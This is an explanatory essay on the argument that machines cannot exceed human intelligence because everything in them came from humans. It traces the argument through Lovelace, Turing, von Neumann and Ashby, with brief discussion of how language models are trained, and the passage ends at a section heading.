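# Can machines exceed human intelligence? The argument from what is put into them

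## What the ceiling claim says

The ceiling claim is the view that a machine cannot exceed human intelligence because everything in it came from humans. People usually trace the idea to a remark that Ada Lovelace published in 1843 about a calculating engine nobody had yet built. A common version is that a machine cannot give out more intelligence than people put into it, just as an engine cannot deliver more energy than it receives. The opposing view is that a machine can gain knowledge nobody gave it, by computing, searching, experimenting and testing.

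The claim is appealing partly because of ordinary experience with made things. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, mentions puppets that cannot breathe and statues that do not reproduce, and grants that it "feels intuitive" for a creation to be less than its creator. He also thinks experience often contradicts this, since plenty of children outdo their parents and characters in novels can outlive their authors by centuries.

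Similar statements appear in technical writing. Yang begins his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), by calling the capabilities of today's language-model systems "fundamentally capped by their human creators". The wording alone doesn't show what kind of cap he means, so this may not be the same claim.

Set out as an argument, the ceiling claim has two premises and a conclusion:

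1. Whatever a machine does comes from what its makers put into it.
2. Nothing can yield more than went into it.
3. So a machine cannot exceed its makers.

The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning throughout the argument. What makers put in, according to premise 1, must be the same thing that cannot increase in premise 2, and "exceed" in the conclusion must mean having more of it. If premise 1 is true of instructions and premise 2 is true of energy, no conclusion about intelligence follows.

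### Perpetual motion

Premise 2 gets most of its authority from the perpetual-motion machine, a hypothetical machine that does work indefinitely with no outside source of energy. "Work" here has its physical meaning, such as lifting a weight or turning a millstone.

Conservation of energy forbids such a machine, and the reasoning is a matter of bookkeeping. Energy can change form but its total cannot change. So the change in the energy stored in a machine, ΔU, equals the heat that flows in, Q, minus the work that the machine does on its surroundings, W:

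ΔU = Q − W

A machine that runs for ever on a finite store has to keep returning to its starting state. Over one full cycle its stored energy ends where it began, so ΔU = 0 and W = Q. Now cut the machine off from its surroundings. No heat flows in, Q = 0, and therefore W = 0. The machine might coast for a long time, but it cannot drive anything. (A petrol engine escapes the argument because somebody keeps filling the tank.)

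In the 12th century, the Indian mathematician Bhaskara II described the overbalanced wheel, a design for perpetual motion. Its weights shift outward on one side, where they pull harder, and inward on the other. But the side where they sit farther out always holds fewer weights, so the two effects cancel and the wheel does not keep turning.

The second law of thermodynamics rules out a subtler design, an engine that conserves energy but draws heat from a single source, such as the sea, and turns all of it into work. The ceiling claim mostly relies on the simpler case of getting out more than went in.

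The ceiling claim depends on the step "cut the machine off". Physicists call a system isolated if it exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, closed if it exchanges energy but no matter, and open if it exchanges both. Arguments about machine intelligence use the terms more loosely, calling a system "closed" if nothing of the relevant kind gets in and "open" if something does. An open system can easily be mistaken for a closed one. Cox's timepiece, an 18th-century clock, looked like a perpetual motion machine to anyone who overlooked the changes in air pressure that powered it.

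A computer is an open system that draws energy from outside, and nobody seriously holds that a clever program would violate conservation of energy. The comparison therefore needs another measurable quantity whose total, like that of energy, cannot rise inside a closed system, and the obvious candidate is information.

A learning system that runs on electricity is open to energy, but it can still be closed to information. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) uses "closed" in this sense for a system that refines its knowledge through repeated exchanges in language "without going out to collect observations in the real world". If such a system also learns only from its own output, with no outside data or test, it runs in a closed loop.

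It helps to define "input" broadly, as anything a system receives from outside (instructions, data, feedback, energy, computing time), and then ask which of these a given version of the argument refers to. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used a similar question to challenge the energy comparison in the 1950s.

### What makers put in

The designer of a pocket calculator gives it procedures for adding and multiplying, but not the answers. An eight-digit calculator accepts about 10^16 different pairs of numbers, and nobody wrote out a table of their sums.

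Suppose a calculator adds 48,271,903 and 7,650,388, a sum its designer never worked out. If "put in" covers whatever follows from the instructions, the designer put in that sum, and premise 1 is true of every calculator. But premise 2 then rules out only results that don't follow from the instructions, so the machine can still produce any number of results its designer never knew. If "put in" covers only what the designer knew, premise 2 is a real restriction, but premise 1 is false because the designer didn't know the sum.

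Programmers don't even write most of the procedure in a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm starts from more or less arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction reduces the network's errors. The programmers supply the algorithm, the design of the network and the data, so on this picture most of what people put in is information.

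Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous number of examples. The resulting model may not answer a question put to it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with a question about the capital of Germany, because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another.

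Almost all of that text is human writing, so today the ceiling claim applies most naturally to pretraining. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes models that grow "increasingly close to the fixed distribution of human text", meaning that their predictions come to match the patterns of what people write. On this account, predicting human text requires only a limited set of abilities.

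However, people have written down more than they understood. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, the website If Anyone Builds It gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars night after night but never found the law behind them. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would score better the more accurately it predicted the planet's position, and Brahe's ignorance of the law would not limit its score.

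This thought experiment is about what the training target rewards, and isn't evidence that any model achieves it. According to a note on the same page, language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. But the thought experiment does distinguish two readings of "information from humans", which can mean the observations people passed on or the theories they had.

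The ceiling looks lowest after pretraining, when developers usually teach the model by demonstration. Verma trained a model on thousands of examples of experts using a search engine. In many of them, the expert searched again when the first results were thin. Given a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned what searching looks like but not when to search again. Verma concludes that imitation can make a model as good as whoever produced the examples, but no better.

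In reinforcement learning, people instead supply a standard for judging results, and they don't need to know any of the results themselves. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the scorer is a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. The rules of a game, a proof checker, software tests or an experiment can serve as a verifier.

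A standard for judging answers can be much easier to supply than the answers themselves. Anyone can check in a few seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but most people need much longer to find those two factors given only 8,051. A person can write the check, and so in one sense fix the answer completely, without knowing what the answer is.

According to Verma, this kind of training removes the demonstrator's ceiling and leaves the model "bounded by what the reward can recognize as good". In one of his runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the scoring had drifted away from what he wanted. So the standard that humans supply can still be inadequate. It is much harder to say whether a machine cannot "yield more than" that standard, since a standard is not a quantity.

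### What "exceed" means

The calculator beats its designer at arithmetic. How much that matters to the ceiling claim depends on the opponent.

| "Exceed" means outdoing | Does a pocket calculator do it, at arithmetic? |
|---|---|
| the designer | Yes |
| the best living expert | Yes, on ordinary sums |
| humanity working together | Doubtful: a big enough room of clerks would keep up |
| anything a human could ever do | No: given time, a person with paper can carry out every step |

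The last row applies to far more than calculators. A patient person could in principle work through any computer program by hand, even if it took a million years. If "could ever do" allows for that, no digital computer will ever exceed humans, even one that outwits everybody alive. The ceiling claim would then be true, but it would give us no information about what such a machine might do next year. A more useful version has to specify how much time and what tools the humans get.

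Definitions in the literature mostly compare the machine with individual people. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine could meet Good's definition and still know less than humanity as a whole.

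Claims about whether machines can exceed humans may seem to conflict only because they compare machines with different people. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that language models learn to mimic humans and yet show "capabilities beyond the scope of any one person". This is compatible with Verma's rule about imitation, which concerns a model copying one source of demonstrations at one skill. A language model copies a great many people who are good at different things, so it can have a broader range of skills than each of them without being better than the best of them at anything.

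Sources also disagree about whether speed should count. Chalmers assumes that getting faster, with no other relevant change, does not count as getting more intelligent. *If Anyone Builds It* treats doing the same things faster and with fewer mistakes as a valid way to surpass a teacher. Its example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which considered possible continuations much as its programmers did at the board but played far better than any of them. By Chalmers's standard, part of the calculator's lead, and of Deep Blue's, would not count as greater intelligence.

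A defender of the ceiling claim will probably reply that arithmetic isn't intelligence. That may be right, but the argument's two premises apply to anything a machine does, so they also imply that a calculator can't exceed its maker at arithmetic. If it does, the argument fails as it stands, and the defender needs to explain why intelligence is different. Critics of the claim also have more to show, because beating people at one task, or at fifty, doesn't establish general superiority. Chalmers suggests comparing specific cognitive capacities one at a time, which doesn't require agreeing on a definition of intelligence, and treating it as an open question how far a gain in one brings gains in others.

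### Every machine, or one method

The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. It can describe a limit on every machine anyone could ever build, or only on machines built in one way.

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim a limit in principle. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) also compares the mathematical obstacles to the impossibility of a perpetual-motion machine. Unlike the ceiling claim, Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't depend on what the makers put in, and if it is sound it would hold even for a machine with unlimited data from any source.

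Chalmers distinguishes two reasons someone might deny that machines will surpass human intelligence. Humans may already be at or near the upper limit of intelligence, or much higher intelligence may be possible but beyond humans' ability to create. The ceiling claim is of the second type. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, but he does not rule out either.

He also has a useful notion of an extendible method for making intelligent systems, one that people can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction routinely produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Copying a human brain in software might not be extendible either, since improving the copy would only bring it closer to the original. He expects machine learning to be extendible. So one method can have a ceiling even if another does not.

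Many present-day statements that sound like the ceiling claim are about particular methods. Yang's thesis describes three limits: models learn inefficiently from small, specialised collections of text, their training relies on a finite stock of human data, and human researchers have to come up with the training algorithms. He proposes a way to loosen each limit, which suggests he doesn't think they hold in principle. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model training on its own output will degrade, but its subtitle, *The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis*, implies that a different technique might avoid this.

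The opposing side makes the same distinction. *If Anyone Builds It* says there is "no theoretical impediment" to a student surpassing its teacher, and treats whether current architectures, training and data are enough as a separate question. Its answer to that question, drafted in early 2025, was "not quite there yet", and a later note adds that AI systems have since begun to do novel mathematical work.

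Establishing a limit in principle requires an argument that covers methods nobody has invented, whereas people can measure the limit of an existing method, though the result applies only to that method. When Verma tested how reinforcement learning had changed his models, he found that accuracy on the first attempt had risen by about two points, while the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen by about three. He interprets this as a sign that the training mostly sharpened abilities the models already had. He used a handful of graphics processors and limits the finding to that scale.

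## Lovelace, Turing and von Neumann on what a machine can originate, 1843–1950

Read literally, the remark behind the ceiling claim is about one machine, the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by the English mathematician Charles Babbage. Babbage lectured on the engine in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, then an obscure military engineer, published an article in French about the lectures in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated the article and added seven notes, lettered A to G, the last of which contains the remark. She wrote the notes in close collaboration with Babbage, and they ran to about three times the length of the article. Nobody built a full-scale engine, so the notes are the main source for its more advanced capabilities, as Fuegi and Francis point out in *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* (2003).

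### What Lovelace denied

In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Lovelace explains the Analytical Engine by comparing it with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add. Addition is enough to produce a table of squares. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 have gaps of 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before, so a machine that starts from 1, 3 and 2 can extend the table indefinitely. But a person has to work out the starting numbers, which takes substantial calculation for a table of logarithms.

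The Analytical Engine could add, subtract, multiply and divide in any order set by punched cards, which Babbage took from the Jacquard loom, where they controlled the woven pattern. It could also repeat a group of cards, or switch to different operations when a specified condition arose. Its users had to know which operations it should perform, but nobody had to work out any of the results beforehand.

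Lovelace describes preparing the cards as investing "a certain capital of analytical labour" in one line so that the engine can produce "a much larger return in another line". In one of her examples, three cards used repeatedly do the work of 330. This is nearly the reverse of the energy comparison, because a limited amount of human labour can produce an unlimited number of results.

She also expected the engine to find things nobody knew. She writes in Note F that some quantities matter to science but take so much labour that people can hardly obtain them. Her example is the Moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for it, but their results agreed exactly on only 101 and differed in sign on fourteen. She attributed most such discrepancies to errors of computation, which the engine would avoid.

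Lovelace writes in Note G that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She adds that people can have it carry out any procedure they are able to specify, and that it can follow mathematical analysis, but that it has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". The natural reading is that a mathematician has to find the relation, and the engine then works out what follows from it. She can't mean that the engine would only print what people already knew.

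Her main example divides the labour in this way. The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions that turn up in many parts of mathematics. Lovelace labels them B₁, B₃, B₅ and so on, and uses the formula

0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

where the A's depend only on n. For n = 1, A₀ is −1/6, so B₁ = 1/6. For n = 2, A₀ is −3/10 and A₁ is 2, so −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃ = 0 and B₃ = −1/30. The next round gives B₅ = 1/42. Each result becomes data for the next step, and the engine could carry on like this indefinitely. People supply the formula, the cards and a few small whole numbers, but none of the fractions.

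The published table of operations for this calculation has the two quantities in one division the wrong way round. An engine that followed it exactly would have produced a wrong number, so even the first well-known program had a consequence its author didn't intend.

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, and she didn't say that no machine could ever do more. The physicist Douglas Hartree quoted her sentence in 1949 and added that it didn't rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself". The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) agreed with Hartree, but pointed out that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too. Turing thought Lovelace had no evidence that would have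 encouraged her to credit the engine with such a power, and no obligation to claim everything that could be claimed for it.

Turing later restates Lovelace's objection as the view that a machine can *only* do what we tell it to do. Lovelace's own sentence doesn't contain "only", although the sentences around it suggest something close. The claim that machines can't exceed human intelligence comes from the version with "only".

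### Novelty and surprise

Turing published his replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. His friend Robin Gandy said Turing meant the paper more as "propaganda" than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy, and the replies do vary in strength.

Turing answers the charge that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that their own original work didn't just grow from a seed a teacher planted, or come from following well-known general principles. If being taught makes a result unoriginal, most human work is unoriginal too. The standard is therefore probably too strict, though this doesn't show that machines are original. A defender of the ceiling claim can answer that people add something of their own to what they learn, but then has to say what it is and why a machine couldn't add it.

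Turing thinks the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise is a better objection, because he can answer it directly. He says machines often surprise him. He guesses that the voltage at one point in a circuit is the same as at another, forgets that he guessed, and is surprised by the result. He expects a critic to say that the surprise comes from his own creative mental act and is no credit to the machine. He answers that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book.

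The critic seems to have a point here, since Turing's surprises came from his own careless assumptions. A dripping tap can also surprise someone who thought they had turned it off, so surprise alone doesn't show that a machine has originated anything.

Turing's account of the error behind the objection is more important than his reply to it. He thinks the objection rests on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are particularly prone, the assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. He grants that this assumption is often useful, but says that people who forget it is false conclude that there is no value in merely working out consequences. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win, yet nobody who has learned them knows the answer.

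The ceiling claim implies that a calculator's designer already knew its sums, which assumes something like this fallacy. Lovelace doesn't commit the fallacy, as her discussion of the Moon shows. Later researchers have tried to formally measure the gap between rules and their consequences.

However, Lovelace allowed that the engine could work out consequences. She denied it the power of "anticipating" truths, which sounds more like knowing where to look. Turing comes closest to answering this in a remark about logic. At each stage of an argument the rules permit a very large number of next steps, and the choice among them distinguishes "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", even if both reason soundly. He suggests that an authority could give a machine some rules for making this choice, and that the machine could produce others itself by generalising from experience. In 1950 no machine had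 demonstrated this.

### The atomic pile and the child machine

In the last part of the paper, Turing returns to Lovelace with two comparisons. A person might "inject" an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Or the idea might be like a neutron entering an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one each neutron leads on average to more than one other, and the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

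Turing thinks most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical, and a single idea may set off a whole theory. If each idea leads on average to r more, one idea from outside results in 1 + r + r² + r³ + … ideas, counting the first. For r below 1 this comes to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

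This is a good reply to the perpetual-motion comparison, because the pile breaks no law of physics. The neutron releases energy already in the fuel, and what makers put into a machine might likewise trigger much more than it contains. But Turing doesn't say what the fuel would be in a mind, and a machine could produce an endless chain of worthless ideas. He asks whether a machine can be supercritical and leaves the question open. He describes the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

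Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead, and educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

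Part of the machine's education would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it did shortly before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. Turing noted that if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the information reaching the pupil couldn't exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. Ten yes-or-no signals, for instance, can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. So he wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language as well.

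The limit applies to what the teacher conveys, but the pupil can learn other things too. Turing attributes the adult mind to its initial state, its education, and "other experience, not to be described as education".

The teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, whereas someone who programs an ordinary calculation aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this contrast, Turing writes, it seems strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. People do write the rules by which the machine learns, and Turing accepts that those rules never change, but they do not determine which habits the machine will acquire.

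Turing also recommends a random element. Suppose you want a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (the answer is 81). You could try 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random until one works. Picking at random saves you from keeping a record of the numbers already tried, and it avoids a long search through a stretch with no solutions. Ashby soon made random variation central to his own answer to the perpetual-motion comparison.

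Turing had little evidence that this would work. He had taught one child machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

### Machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann had already considered a similar threshold for machines that build other machines. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in September 1948, sets out what amounts to a precise version of the ceiling claim. If machine A can build machine B, then A must in some way contain a complete description of B, as well as the equipment to read and follow it. So A has to be more complicated than B, and each generation should be simpler than the last.

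Von Neumann found this plausible and also in plain contradiction with nature. Organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex. To resolve the conflict he designed a machine on paper. He gave a fuller account in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, and has three components:

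- A, a constructor, which builds any machine X when it receives a description of X, written φ(X);
- B, a copier, which duplicates any description;
- C, a controller, which makes B copy φ(X), makes A build X, attaches the spare copy to X and releases the result.

So far, no machine has produced anything more complex than what was put into it. A can build something larger than itself, but only from a description as complex as the product, and B only copies. Now let X be A + B + C. The machine A + B + C, carrying φ(A + B + C), reproduces itself completely by building another A + B + C and giving it a copy of φ(A + B + C).

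This works because A follows the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would need to include another, and so on for ever.

Von Neumann then adds a device, D, to the description alone. A machine A + B + C carrying φ(A + B + C + D) builds A + B + C + D and passes on the same description. The offspring has all its parent's parts plus D, but D was in the description from the start. The growth ends after one generation, because the offspring carries a description of itself and can only build a copy of itself.

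Any further growth requires a new description, and one possible source is a random change to the existing one. A change in the part that describes A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile. If the change is in the part for D, the offspring still works, makes a modified device D′ and passes the change on to its descendants.

Von Neumann held that complexity is "degenerative" below some critical size, so that machines can only build machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, the process can become "explosive", with each machine building others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also had no definition of complexity. He wanted the term to refer to the difficulty of what an object can do rather than how intricate the object is, but he said nobody yet knew how to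 measure it.

The self-reproducing machine is the well-supported part of von Neumann's argument. His first version ignored fuel and energy. In 1952 he began a more rigorous one, on an endless grid of square cells that could each be in any of 29 states, but he left it unfinished. Burks later showed how to complete the design. One such machine is enough to refute the principle that a maker must be more complicated than its product.

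The critical size remained a conjecture. To prove it, von Neumann would have had to show that no smaller machine could do the same, and he said he couldn't prove that his constructions were the best possible. He also didn't show that machines can keep improving. In his unfinished manuscript, he promises firm positive answers on construction and self-reproduction, but says the question of evolution from less to more efficient machines first needs a clearer formulation, particularly of "efficiency".

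### When the designer cannot explain the result

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a test of whether a machine originates anything. They thought the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, encouraged programmers to fool the judges. To pass their Lovelace test, according to R&D World's summary, a machine has to produce something creative in a way its designer cannot explain.

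To pass the Lovelace test, a program must produce a result that its programmer can't explain even afterwards. Surprise isn't enough, since programs often give results that nobody anticipated, as Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* grants. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) likewise denies that surprising results amount to creativity. Turing's example of the voltages would fail the test because he knew afterwards exactly what had gone wrong.

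The difficulty is deciding what counts as an explanation. If tracing every step is enough, a designer with a full record and unlimited time can explain anything a digital computer does, and no program can pass. If a person must be able to grasp the explanation, inexplicable behaviour is easy to produce. Turing remarked that most of the programs we could put into a machine would make it do things we couldn't make sense of, or would regard as completely random.

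Whether an output can be explained also depends on who is explaining it. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict the next reply by studying the earlier ones. Turing could explain the program's output and outsiders could not, although the output was the same for both. A designer's failure to explain a result can therefore reflect only the designer's knowledge and patience, not how original the result is.

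Explaining how a result was reached does not make it less original. A mathematician who remembers every step that led to a new proof, and why she tried each one, still has a new proof. It would be odd to judge a machine more harshly because it kept good records. It seems more useful to ask whether the result is correct, whether anyone had it before, and whether it was already in what the machine was given.

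The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that the 2001 test has no clear or measurable parameters. In his alternative, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator sets constraints that the machine's creation has to meet, and nobody has to judge whether the creation is surprising. This makes the test easier to score, but a machine could pass it by following its designer's instructions exactly, and Lovelace never doubted that a machine could do that.

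## Ashby's answer to the perpetual-motion comparison, 1952–1956

Turing compared a creative mind to an atomic pile but didn't say what the fuel would be. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, gave a more definite answer. His book *Design for a Brain* (1952) tries to explain how the nervous system, if it is only a mechanism, could adapt to its surroundings. That year he also published the paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, and in 1956 he set out a general argument in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*.

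Ashby imagines a critic who argues that a machine must have a designer, can select only what the designer made it to select, and therefore can do no more than the designer can. Ashby finds this argument plausible enough to need a careful answer.

### The stoker and the coal

Ashby begins with a parallel from medieval engineering. Engineers then knew about levers, cogs and pulleys, and he supposes they must often have said that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than he put in, so no machine could ever amplify a man's power. The premise is correct for a machine with no other source of energy, but the conclusion is wrong, because by Ashby's time one man shovelling coal into a furnace could keep every wheel in a factory turning.

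The stoker breaks no law of physics. Lifting a kilogram of coal by a metre takes about 10 joules of work, and burning it releases roughly 25 million joules, which the stoker didn't supply. Energy is conserved in both the lifting and the burning, but the two stages involve separate amounts of energy, and the second can be far larger than the first. The mistake in the medieval argument was to treat the man and his machine as a closed system.

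Ashby wanted to amplify intelligence as machines amplify physical power. A workman in Ashby's day had about a thousand horsepower available, while his own muscles supplied roughly a tenth of one. Ashby remarks that an amplifier with the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. It's hard to know what such a score would mean. He needed a quantity he could measure, and he chose selection.

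### What a selection amplifier amplifies

Ashby thought producing answers was easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits are enough to specify one. A molecule of air that turns left or right at each collision also produces a string of binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre produce the equation over a hundred thousand times a second. But they produce cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the wrong versions, and so becomes "not more but less productive".

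On this view, solving a problem means picking the right item from a set. Picking one of N equally likely items is a selection of log₂N bits, or 1 bit for one of two items and 5.7 bits for one card from a pack of 52. The amount depends on the set as well as on the item. In Ashby's example, a man who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, a 1-bit selection. His secretary then picks Green's number from the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a 15.6-bit selection. Ashby concludes that some amplification has occurred.

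The arithmetic is right, but the example is weaker than it looks. Once the man had narrowed his choice to Brown and Green, the secretary could dial only two numbers. An eavesdropper who knew this would learn 1 bit from the number she dialled. The man's knowledge of the two plumbers and the directory compiler's work had already settled the other 14.6 bits.

Ashby more or less concedes this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He holds that a selection made in stages can't exceed the sum of the stages, measured in bits, and he calls this limit absolute. For instance, a 2-bit selection followed by a 3-bit selection can't single out one card from 52, because that takes at least 0.7 bits more. So an amplifier works by what he calls supplementation, in which a small input controls the flow from a large reservoir but isn't really amplified. A crane driver succeeds by "calling in King Coal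 to help him". Ashby's simplest example of an amplifier is a boy who moves heavy loads by getting his father to do it.

Ashby thinks both descriptions are right. The designer of a crane should know that it creates no power, while the people on the quayside care whether the ship gets loaded. The source of the supplement matters most for the ceiling claim, and it differs a good deal between his examples.

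| First selection | Larger selection that follows | Source of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two plumbers to ring (1 bit) | One number out of 50,000 (15.6 bits) | The telephone directory |
| Which of three devices to order from a catalogue (1.6 bits) | A year of corrections to the mains voltage, hundreds a second | The manufacturer's design, and the voltage itself |
| How to build a thermostat (say 1,000 bits) | A year of corrections to a water bath, 100 a day (36,500 bits) | The temperature of the bath |

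The voltage stabiliser does something far beyond its buyer's ability, but only because the manufacturer knew how to design one. A machine like this can outdo its owner while containing only what people put into it. The thermostat is a better example because its designer supplies a rule for heating and cooling but can't know in advance which correction the bath will need at a given moment. That information comes from the bath. On Ashby's figures, the designer gets about 36 times as much selection as he put in.

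He doesn't get 36 times as much intelligence, though. A thermostat that runs for ten years makes ten times as many correct selections as it would in one year, but it isn't any cleverer. Counting selections measures how much a machine has done, not how difficult the work was. To answer the critic, Ashby needs a machine that finds something its designer couldn't have specified.

### Random settings and a veto

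Ashby's general method is to generate possibilities at random and reject them until one meets a stated condition. The system with the problem is called X, and the device that does the rejecting is called S. The designer builds S to come to rest only when the condition holds in X. Until then, S keeps disturbing X. The pair can therefore settle only in a state that solves the problem, and the designer doesn't need to know which state that will be.

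Ashby built the homeostat from four boxes of electrical components that act on one another through a tangle of feedbacks. Its four needles must stay stable at their central positions. A bystander can set the connections any way he likes. If the needles don't settle, the machine changes the conditions inside the boxes, taking new values from a table of random numbers until they do.

Ashby provided about 300,000 combinations and hadn't worked out in detail which ones would restore stability. If only one of them worked, finding it would be an 18.2-bit selection. If one in a hundred worked, finding one would be a 6.6-bit selection and would take about a hundred attempts on average.

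Ashby anticipates the objection that the variation still comes from the designer, who supplied the table. He replies that the designer could connect a noisy vacuum tube instead. The variety would then be inexhaustible, and none of it would come from the designer.

Ashby also proves that if the process in such a system reaches a limit, the limit satisfies the condition. He doesn't prove that the process will reach one. His example problem is to find a way of organising a society so that it has fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 crimes of violence a week, and a minimum income of more than £500 a year for each family. If no such organisation exists, the machine will search for ever.

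Ashby expected the "basic drive of nature" towards equilibrium to carry the process along. Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025), discusses a similar claim from *Design for a Brain*, that all isolated systems whose present state determines the next go towards equilibrium. Shalizi calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states without settling, although he thinks Ashby was on to something.

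When the settings are random, a simpler argument is enough. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance p of producing a setting that works and stays in place. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/100, this is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. The argument holds only if p is above zero, and p can't be too small if the method is to be useful.

### Bigelow's objection

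In March 1952, Ashby spoke about a mechanical chess player at the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His contribution fills four pages of the proceedings (Asaro 1999, *Bibliography*). Julian Bigelow, who had been chief engineer of von Neumann's computer at Princeton, objected that random motion adds no information.

Bigelow was right about this, and Ashby's own account of randomness explains why. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a source counts as random if it is uncorrelated with the system under study, even if it has a definite cause. The digits of π are fully determined, but an experimenter could use them to assign treatments to plots of land because they are probably unrelated to the soil. Similarly, a source uncorrelated with chess can't carry information about which moves are good. If someone attached a noisy vacuum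 tube to a poor chess program and did nothing else, the program would still play poorly and would also become erratic.

The machine could still outplay its designer. The random source only has to supply ways of playing, including some the designer would have dismissed. Information about whether they are any good comes from the results of the games. If each game ends in a win or a loss, its result provides at most 1 bit, so a thousand games provide at most 1,000 bits, none of which the designer needed to have.

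Roger Conant describes Ashby's 1952 paper in much the same way in his introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, part of a 1981 collection of Ashby's work. He writes that a machine that can use information from its own experience can eventually show "more design" than its designer put in, and that its true designer is then the person together with the environment. Ashby later made the point about information as firmly as Bigelow had, writing in *What is an Intelligent Machine?* (1961) that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information.

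Chess is an awkward example for Ashby, however. A human opponent brings in something the designer didn't supply. If the machine plays only against a copy of itself, the designer has supplied the rules and both players, and every result follows from these and the random moves. The machine might still improve a great deal, because the designer doesn't know all the consequences of the rules. But it would improve by using computing time to work out those consequences, not by learning about the world.

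### How long the search takes

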